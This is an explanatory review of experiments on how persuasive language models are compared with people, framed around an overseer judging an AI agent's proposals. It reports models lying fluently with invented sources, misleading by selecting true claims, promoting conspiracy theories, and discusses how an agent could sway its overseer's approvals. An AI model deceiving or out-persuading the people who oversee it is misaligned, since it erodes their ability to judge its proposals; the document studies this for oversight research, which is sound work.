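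In their detailed scores, the raters put the model ahead of people on clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most questions of substance, such as evidence and originality. Its better presentation didn't lead to noticeably more wins. This is mildly encouraging for the condition that an overseer's ratings should follow merit more than presentation. However, the raters always heard an experienced opponent answer the model, while Hugh often hears only from Arthur. The raters' own opinions also tended to shift towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether it was the model or the person.

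### Averaging the studies

In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled experiments that directly compared models with people. A meta-analysis combines separate studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The researchers searched five databases up to 22 May 2025, found 112 different records, and included the 7 studies that met their criteria. These had 17,422 participants and gave 12 estimates of the gap in persuasiveness between models and people. The studies include the experiments by Bai, Goldstein, Karinshak, Salvi and Chen and their colleagues, as well as one on health stories and one that used quiz questions.

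The studies measured persuasion on different scales, so the researchers converted each gap into a common unit called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = J × (average for the model − average for people) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, so *g* gives the gap as a fraction of that variation. J is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N participants. With 300 participants, J is 0.997, so it barely changes *g*.

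The pooled difference between models and people was *g* = 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a policy have a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (an illustrative figure), the models lead by half a point, with an interval from about 1 point behind people to about 2 points ahead. Limiting the analysis to peer-reviewed studies gave *g* = 0.05, and leaving out any single study didn't make the result statistically significant. One test suggested that small studies might be skewing the average, but another showed no sign of missing studies.

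The researchers also calculated I², the share of the variation between the estimates that comes from real differences between studies rather than chance in who took part. It was 76%, whereas 0% would mean that all 12 estimates could be of the same gap.

I² is the share of variation that reflects real differences, not the size of those differences, but we can estimate their size roughly from the published figures. The confidence interval implies that the pooled result has a standard error of about 0.036. If all 12 estimates counted equally, their variance would be 12 × 0.036², or about 0.016. An I² of 76% means that about 0.012 of this is real variation, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. Most of the true gaps would then lie within two standard deviations of the average, between about −0.2 and 0.24. On the illustrative opinion scale, that range runs from a 5-point advantage for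 people to a 6-point advantage for models, depending on the setting.

Models can be clearly better than people at some kinds of persuasion even if the average difference is near zero. Suppose models beat people by 6 points in conversation and lose by 6 points when telling stories. They are equal on average, but anyone who wants to persuade with a model will choose conversation. An agent that can choose how to present its proposals can do the same, so an overseer should worry more about the settings where models do best than about the average.

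Twelve estimates are too few to show which settings favour models over people. When Hölbling and colleagues examined the model, the format and the subject matter one at a time, none made a significant difference. When they combined all three in one calculation, these accounted for 82% of the real variation, and models did better in conversations than in single messages by about half a standard deviation. In the same calculation, GPT-3 was significantly more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that, with so few studies, the calculation may have fitted noise.

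The mix of studies shows why it is hard to separate the causes:

| Model | Estimates from single messages | Estimates from conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 |

The GPT-3 models only wrote messages, and the Claude models only held conversations. Only GPT-4 did both, but its conversations were political debates and its messages were stories about health. Any difference between the formats could therefore come from the subjects, unless we assume that the subject matters equally for every model. The estimates also combine effects on opinions, ratings and intentions, and the human comparisons range from volunteers to campaign advertisements.

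### Newer models against campaign advertisements

The models in the meta-analysis all date from early 2025 or before, and researchers have since tested stronger ones. In August 2025, three members of the team that had compared Claude with campaign material repeated the exercise with 12,988 people. Their paper, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), tested one model each from OpenAI (GPT-4.1), xAI (Grok 4), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and none of them refused to persuade. On college fees for immigrants, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the least persuasive, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8. A short advertisement raised it by 13.5.

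Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in the general abilities of models have made them substantially more persuasive. Setting their figures beside those from March 2025 makes this less clear:

| Experiment | Rise in support with chatbots | Rise in support with advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, March 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 20.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Immigration, August 2025 (average of four models) | 20.3 points | 13.5 points |
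| Minimum wage, March 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 12.5 points | 9.7 points |
| Minimum wage, August 2025 (average of four models) | 13.6 points | 5.9 points |

The chatbots did about as well in August as in March. The gap opened mostly because the advertisements did worse. For the minimum wage, a technical fault showed the August participants a blank page instead of an advertisement. The 5.9 figure is the March result of 9.7, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. Without the adjustment, the chatbots' lead would be about half as large. Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet's earlier results on both issues by 2 to 3 points, but the chatbots wrote more than twice as much per conversation in August, which may have helped.

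There is fairly good evidence that chatbots were more persuasive than short advertisements by August 2025, at least on immigration, where both were tested on the same group of people. The evidence that chatbots became much more persuasive between March and August is weak. In November 2025, the researchers tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but left out the advertisements because they considered that comparison settled. An advertisement is a poor stand-in for a skilled person who can listen and respond, and later experiments have compared models with trained debaters and professional canvassers.

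## Can trained or professional persuaders still beat a model?

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far of whether people who persuade for a living can still beat a model. The AI was more persuasive than every group of people the researchers recruited, and it lost its lead only when they made it write as briefly and as slowly as a person. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, meaning they put their plans on record before collecting data. They published the results in June 2026 and revised the paper in November.

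### How the experiments worked

In the first three experiments, each persuadee rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. Every proposal came with a drawback. One was to raise the state pension age even if more people in demanding jobs have to work into their late 60s. A website then matched the persuadee at random with an AI or a human persuader, and the two took turns sending typed messages. A typical conversation had seven turns and took 14 minutes. Afterwards the persuadee rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was a person or a machine, though knowing this had made little difference in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

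The AI side consisted of six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. The researchers told them to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in the 19-model study behind AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*

About one in twenty persuadees left after being matched with a partner. In the first two experiments, people left more often when talking with a human than with the AI, which could bias the comparison if those who left were unusually easy or hard to persuade. The team recalculated the AI's lead under worst-case assumptions about who had left, and the AI stayed ahead.

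### Four groups of people

The researchers tried to give the human persuaders every advantage. The table shows the terms they offered each group, the group's persuasive effect in percentage points, and the AI's lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the best tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
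| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | £24 an hour, plus prizes and bonuses | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, plus prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus prizes and bonuses | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The random laypeople came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and they resemble the human persuaders in many earlier experiments. The AI's effect was more than two and a half times that of the laypeople.

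Before the main experiments, the team held a tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers argued with 2,634 persuadees, and those who changed opinions most advanced to the next round. About the top tenth were invited to compete against the AI. The researchers had in mind the forecasting tournaments that identified "superforecasters", people who predict world events consistently better than their peers. The tournament's best performers were more persuasive than random laypeople, with an effect of 7.2 points compared with 4.7.

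The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they averaged almost nine years of competitive experience. Four were world champions and eleven were continental champions. They also chose the ten proposals that everyone argued for, by discussing and voting on which ones they could argue for best. Even so, they did only about a point better than the laypeople from the tournament.

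The canvassers came from a British firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They did slightly worse than the tournament laypeople, perhaps because canvassers mostly work face to face but had to type here. Canvassing experience may also help less with policy arguments than with the causes canvassers usually work for.

All the persuaders except the random laypeople had a financial incentive to try hard. The four best persuaders in each group won £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Tournament laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 times their persuasiveness relative to the AI. A debater who matched the AI would have received £15 per conversation, but debaters averaged about £8.50.

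To check whether the average hid a few people who did beat the AI, the team estimated a separate effect for every persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people because some debaters took part twice. The highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average of 13.9 in those experiments. Because a handful of conversations gives only a noisy measure of ability, their method pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average, which makes outliers less likely to show up. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 seemed to beat the AI by a statistically significant margin, fewer than the 16 or so expected by luck if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

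The AI also led on each of the ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable, who had less room to move. It was also smaller among persuadees who knew relatively much about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). A well-informed overseer would therefore probably be somewhat harder to sway, but the AI would still have a large advantage over a human advocate.

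### Coaching the debaters

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so the researchers tested whether persuaders could too. In the second experiment, 43 of the 56 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each had moved the persuadee, and check what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Then they argued for the same proposals again, for the same prizes and bonuses.

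After the coaching, the debaters wrote more like the AI. Their messages grew by about 10 words, or 19%, and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

The AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Its comparable lead before coaching was 6.0 points, based only on the AI's results in the first experiment. The 4.6 in the table pools three experiments. The lead therefore narrowed by 1.9 points, which is more than the debaters improved. No debaters returned without coaching, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the tool from that of further practice.

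The coaching may have achieved so little because the debaters still made far fewer claims than the AI. It added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five, while the AI made about 37.

### Making the AI write like a person

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second. To test whether the AI led because it could produce far more text in the same time, the researchers added a slowed-down AI to the second experiment, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

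The delay was simple to impose. The program held back each message for a time drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 92 seconds, with the extremes cut off. Length was harder because models follow word limits only loosely, and some consistently wrote too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, calculated so that its average over the whole experiment would match the debaters':

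target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations that have taken place. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. Averaging 45 words over the rest would bring its overall average to 51. The method matched only the average length, so individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

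Under these limits, the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the slowed-down version by 4.2 points, almost exactly its lead over the debaters. The slowed-down AI's messages were slightly shorter than the debaters', because its limit was based on their messages before coaching and they wrote longer ones after coaching. The result suggests that an overseer could reduce an agent's influence by limiting how much it may write.

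### Claims or confidence

The researchers' explanation for the AI's lead is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims and the slowed-down version about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims predicted the average persuasive effect very closely, with an R² of 0.89. This means that differences in the number of claims account for 89% of the variation in effect between the groups. (They measured claims on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.)

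The persuadees' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by almost 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and the AI seemed more human to them.

However, the R² compares group averages, which are much easier to predict than individual conversations, and those two experiments had only four human groups. The limits also cut the AI's words, speed and claims together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Perhaps people lose interest when they wait a minute and a half for each reply.

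The debaters' results also don't fully fit the explanation that the AI persuades by making more claims. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, yet it was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, it should have won. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared people and AI at equal numbers of claims, including the slowed-down AI, people were 1.4 points ahead, just short of statistical significance. Each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive, for instance because they chose claims that answered the persuadee's objections. Claim density can still explain why the AI wins when nobody limits it, because it then makes enough extra claims to outweigh any such advantage.

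Another possible explanation is that models sound surer of themselves. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders try to influence people's answers to a quiz. They counted hedges such as "maybe" and "probably", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "completely" and "totally". Claude used more maximizers than the human persuaders did, and this statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its roughly 8-point lead. Hedges and boosters accounted for none of it. Liu and colleagues warned that they had counted words without regard to context, and that maximizers might stand in for some unmeasured feature of Claude's writing.

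Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether confident wording explained the AI's lead in the conversations from their study, and found that it didn't. This should be fairly good news for overseers, because a listener can check a factual claim but not a confident tone. But overseers benefit only if somebody checks the claims.

### Whether the claims were true

The researchers used an automated system to extract every factual claim from the persuaders' messages and check it against the web. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

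Persuadees could barely tell how accurate the claims were. The correlation between actual and perceived accuracy was only 0.05, so actual accuracy explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in perceived accuracy. A persuadee who heard mostly false claims trusted them about as much as one who heard mostly true ones.

The persuadees had no special training and weren't paid to catch mistakes. With 37 claims in 14 minutes, they had at most 23 seconds per claim on average, including any time spent writing replies. Hugh could spend longer on each claim and give some of the checking to assistants. But the result suggests that he can't rely on false claims to sound wrong, so unless he checks the claims, his ratings could depend on how many Arthur makes. That would break the condition that ratings should follow a proposal's merit rather than its presentation.

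### Donations

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, and they may be slower to act on a new opinion than to report one. The same team had found that an AI's effect on attitudes need not match its effect on behaviour, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at prompting political action. In the fourth experiment, they therefore measured whether the people being persuaded would give away money.

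The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. Their opponent was Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which had worked in their research on political action. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, each person being persuaded could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

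The AI raised almost 15 pence more per person than the canvassers, a lead of 14.7 percentage points in the share of the bonus donated. The lead was 10.8 points in the June version of the paper. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave more.

The people being persuaded also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, even though the AI's instructions covered only one of them. The other techniques included stirring emotions and helping people plan how they would give. They also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Because the AI was rated higher on everything, the ratings may partly reflect a general liking for it, so they don't show which technique led to the donations.

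### Months later

In September 2026, at least three and a half months after the original conversations, the researchers measured how much of the change in opinion had lasted. The AI's persuasive effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect by about 95%, from 7.3 to 0.4. The gap between them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so it is weaker evidence than the main experiments. People who answer a survey months later may also differ from those who don't. Still, it suggests that a single conversation with an AI doesn't permanently change someone's politics. The effect seems to fade over months rather than weeks, since Chen and colleagues found that more than half of their chatbot's effect remained after five weeks.

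The fading of persuasive effects protects voters more than overseers. A voter whom a chatbot persuaded in May may be back to their old opinion by an election in November. But if Hugh approves a proposal on the day he reads it, Arthur will have acted by the time Hugh's enthusiasm wears off. Hugh could postpone approvals that are hard to reverse, but on these figures he might have to wait months.

### What the experiments leave out

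One limit Hackenburg and colleagues point out is that all the conversations took place in text. People might do better by voice, on video or in person, where they can build rapport. Other research gives only weak support for this. It found that political messages are slightly more persuasive on video than in text, but that adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. The limit also matters less for overseers than for voters, because today's agents mostly submit their proposals in writing.

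The persuadees had volunteered to hold a long conversation, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found little sign that AI had swayed voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% of them replied. Tadepalli also suspects that people who sign up for such experiments don't hold their opinions very strongly. These are good reasons to doubt that the AI's lead would carry over to an election, but they apply less to Hugh, who may have no opinion about a proposal until he reads it.

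The persuaders and the people they tried to persuade were also strangers who discussed a given proposal only once. An overseer may work with the same agent for months and learn when to distrust it, or may come to trust it too much.

Finally, the stakes were small. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) accepts that the AI's lead over experts is robust but calls the set-ups contrived. He thinks Hackenburg and colleagues substantially overstate their donation result, because people may treat fractions of a pound differently from larger sums. The people being persuaded were also giving away a bonus rather than money they already had. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves say that the results may differ for large or regular donations, votes, and decisions about whether to follow public-health advice.

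## Can models talk people into false answers as well as true ones?

Many of an overseer's decisions have a right answer, even if he only learns it later, unlike the policy questions in most of the experiments so far. For example, the hospital's new booking software either loses appointments or it doesn't. Two lines of research use questions like this, one with a quiz and the other with conspiracy theories, and in both, researchers had models argue for false answers as well as true ones.

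### A quiz with money at stake

The quiz is the one Liu and colleagues used to study confident wording. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues first reported it in May 2025 in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, and the team later revised and retitled the paper and listed Liu first. They recruited 1,242 Americans and randomly assigned them to take the quiz or to be persuaders. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone, two fifths chatted with a human persuader, and two fifths with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

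Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some tested general knowledge, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh", who never existed, lacked a written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks' time. The researchers gave persuaders the right answers to the first two kinds of question, but for forecasts showed them only the trend over the previous two weeks.

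For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful. Everyone earned £5, and the researchers paid £10 bonuses to the 50 most persuasive persuaders, the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a persuader, and the 25 most accurate who worked alone.

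Claude's instructions described the exercise as a game in which it could lie, and it lied fluently. One question was whether Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. Claude had to argue that it was, and said that historical documents supported this. When the quiz taker asked which ones, Claude invented more detail, citing a monastery register in Erfurt and some early letters.

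| Persuader | Compliance rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.2% |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% |
| Human, arguing for the right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| Human, arguing for the wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than people whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer, and its lead was about three times as large for the wrong answer. Bonuses went to the most accurate quiz takers, so the advice they received affected their chances of extra pay.

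Claude's lead in truthful persuasion is less certain than its lead in deceptive persuasion. Without twelve easy questions that more than 90% of people got right working alone, its truthful lead fell to 2.7 points, which could be chance, while its deceptive lead stayed at about 10 points. On the remaining questions, quiz takers gave the wrong answer half the time when Claude argued for it.

Talking to a persuader also made quiz takers more confident in their answers. Average confidence was 66.5 out of 100 for those who worked alone, 75.3 for those who talked to a human persuader and 78.9 for those who talked to Claude. Across right and wrong advice combined, those who talked to Claude answered about 69% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than those who worked alone. So if Hugh feels surer after hearing Arthur's case, that is little evidence that he is right.

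### How honest an adviser has to be

Suppose a quiz taker can choose Claude or a person as an adviser. If the adviser argues for the right answer on a share *q* of the questions, the expected share of right answers is

*q* × (truthful compliance) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − deceptive compliance)

When *q* is one half, this gives 0.5 × 88.6 + 0.5 × 54.3, or about 71%, for Claude, and 0.5 × 85.1 + 0.5 × 64.6, or about 75%, for the person. The person is the better adviser here because they are less persuasive, and so do less damage when their advice is wrong.

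Claude helps by 3.5 points more than the person does when the adviser is truthful, and does 10.3 points more harm when the adviser is deceptive. If *q* is the share of questions on which the adviser is truthful, the two effects balance when *q* × 3.5 = (1 − *q*) × 10.3, or *q* ≈ 0.75. Claude is therefore the better adviser only if it is truthful on more than about three questions in four.

This threshold is approximate. The interval for Claude's truthful lead runs from 0.8 points, which would put the threshold at 93%, to 6.1 points, which would put it at 63%. The compliance rates also count a forecast as right if it follows the recent trend, although the outcome broke the trend in 4 of the 18 forecasts. Leaving out the forecasts gives a threshold of 73%. Using the accuracy figures, which score forecasts by what happened, gives 62%. Accuracy is then 69% with Claude and 70% with the person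 when each is truthful half the time.

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12.2 points when truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when deceptive, so it has to be truthful on more than about 55% of questions to be better than no adviser. For a human adviser, who moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction, the threshold is 50%.

An overseer mostly cares about the quality of what he approves. Suppose Arthur makes 100 good proposals and 100 bad ones, and Hugh accepts them as often as the quiz takers accepted Claude's answers. Hugh approves about 89 of the good ones and 46 of the bad ones, so about 34% of his approvals are bad. If Arthur were only as persuasive as the human persuaders, Hugh would approve 85 good proposals and 35 bad ones, and 29% of his approvals would be bad.

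### Learning to distrust the persuader

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz. It began about 13 points ahead in compliance, and its lead fell by about one point with each further question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. The human persuaders stayed about equally persuasive throughout.

The quiz takers became more resistant only to Claude's false arguments, and they followed its truthful ones as often at the end as at the beginning. Those who had rejected one of Claude's false arguments were much less likely to comply with Claude afterwards. Rejecting a false argument from a human persuader had no such effect.

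Knowing that their partner was an AI probably wasn't the reason. About 91% of the people who talked to Claude recognized it as an AI. About half of those who talked to a person also thought their partner was an AI, and they complied as much as the rest of that group. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that Claude's style was responsible. It repeated the same phrases more than people did, and a confident speaker may lose more credibility when a listener catches a mistake.

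This is good news for an overseer who works with the same agent for a long time. However, the researchers revealed the right answers only at the end, so quiz takers had to rely on what they already knew to catch Claude's false claims. Hugh will likewise learn to distrust Arthur on subjects Hugh understands, but he may keep trusting Arthur on others.

### A second model, and the role of confidence

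In a follow-up, 374 people took the quiz with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and 185 took it alone. The researchers replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracies, because people may care more about those topics. One question was whether the CIA had tested LSD on unwitting citizens, and the correct answer was yes.

DeepSeek raised participants' accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for wrong ones. It was better than the first experiment's human persuaders at leading people to wrong answers, but no better at leading them to right ones. This comparison with humans is weaker than the one for Claude, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and some of the questions differed. On these figures, DeepSeek would have to argue for the right answer on about two thirds of questions for people to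 do better with it than without it.

The figures may make deception look easier than it is. People working alone already got about 70% of the questions right, so a persuader could raise accuracy by at most 30 points but lower it by as much as 70. Odds account for this better than percentage points do. In the first experiment, the odds of a right answer were about 2.4 to 1 without a persuader, 4.7 to 1 when Claude was truthful, and 1.2 to 1 when it was deceptive. That is roughly a doubling and a halving, so by this measure Claude was about equally persuasive for true and false answers.

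Schoenegger and colleagues explain Claude's lead partly by the confidence heuristic, people's tendency to take a speaker's certainty as a sign of knowledge. Claude's messages were also longer, averaging 29 words against 13 for people. Length seemed to explain part of the lead when the researchers examined it alone, but not when they also accounted for other features of Claude's wording. Emotional content had no significant effect. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that confident wording didn't explain the AI's lead in their policy conversations, so it may matter mainly in short exchanges where a listener has little else to judge by.

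### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Unlike the quiz takers, who had no attachment to their answers, people who believe a conspiracy theory are often attached to it. Many psychologists have thought that evidence does little to change their minds because the belief meets a need for certainty or control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general to address each believer's own reasons.

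American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A model condensed each theory into a short statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to argue against the theory and could see their reasons for believing it. The control group talked with the model about something unrelated. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

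Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 in the second, a reduction of about a fifth. After the first experiment, 27.4% of those who had discussed their theory with the model rated that theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months and found no significant return to the old belief. Even if everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Changes in policy opinions faded much more in the experiments by Chen and Hackenburg and their colleagues. Perhaps someone who learns that a piece of evidence for a theory is wrong has less reason to return to the theory than a voter has to return to an old preference.

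NZ Herald's *Chats with AI bots found to damp conspiracy theory beliefs*, a reprinted Financial Times article, reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true and the rest as misleading. Rand, one of the study's authors, said that in a follow-up experiment the model did just as well without its polite manner.

In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Meagan Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, explained that the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. Their summary still reports a reduction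 of about 20% that lasts two months. The 16.8 and 12.3 point figures come from the original version, so the exact sizes are less certain than the overall result.

A model can draw on well-known rebuttals when it argues against an old conspiracy theory, but new theories don't have them yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, soon after each event. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, 1,514 believers took part, and a chatbot built on Google's Gemini models could counter the theories even while few facts were known. The chatbot was instructed to admit when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion.

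### Talking people into them

The 2024 study left open whether models change minds only because they have the facts on their side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models argue for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. Belief therefore had about as much room to rise as to fall, unlike accuracy in the quiz. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

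The experiment had no control group because similar earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief among people who talked with an AI about something else. The table shows how far each model moved belief, in points, and what share of its claims were false when it argued for a theory.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
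|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Neither the ordinary GPT-4o nor the version without safeguards was significantly better at arguing for a conspiracy theory than against it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence.

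Every participant whose model had promoted a theory then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99% ended at 10%. These conditions were close to the best case for correction, because the rebuttal came immediately and the model had the whole earlier conversation and the information that it was deceptive. Because the corrections were immediate, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without them.

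### Misleading with true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It became much worse at promoting theories but stayed about as good at debunking them, which suggests that checking facts could help protect an overseer.

Part of the drop occurred because the model didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was told to. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's. The researchers hadn't preregistered this experiment separately, so they treat its results as exploratory.

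The model could still persuade people of false theories using mostly true claims. In the three GPT-4o experiments, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues compare this with paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A model can pick out suggestive facts, leave out the context, or put two true claims side by side so that they seem connected.

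Results from newer models are similar. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims less than half as often as Gemini 3 Pro but raised belief in the theories more. This suggests that a persuader needs few false claims, though it doesn't prove that they add nothing, because the models differ in many other ways.

Arthur's case for the booking software was misleading in the same way. Hugh could catch most of the false claims in a Gemini conversation by having his assistants check each one, but checking would do little against a model that misleads by selecting true claims. He would also have to judge whether the claims together support the conclusion, which is harder and can depend on facts he has never seen.

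A model can also be built to resist such instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and in most of the rest it argued against the theory. Of its claims, 3.6% were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok, each with its maker's default safeguards, complied in 88% to 97% of conversations.

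### Where truth still has an advantage

On average, models persuaded people of false theories as easily as they persuaded them of the truth, unless the models had to be truthful. Costello and colleagues think the models persuade by supplying many apparent facts, which people can't check during a conversation, so whether a claim is true has little effect on how persuasive it is. In both the quiz and these experiments, people heard only one side, so the results don't show how well a false argument would persuade people if a second model answered it, as in proposals for debate between models.

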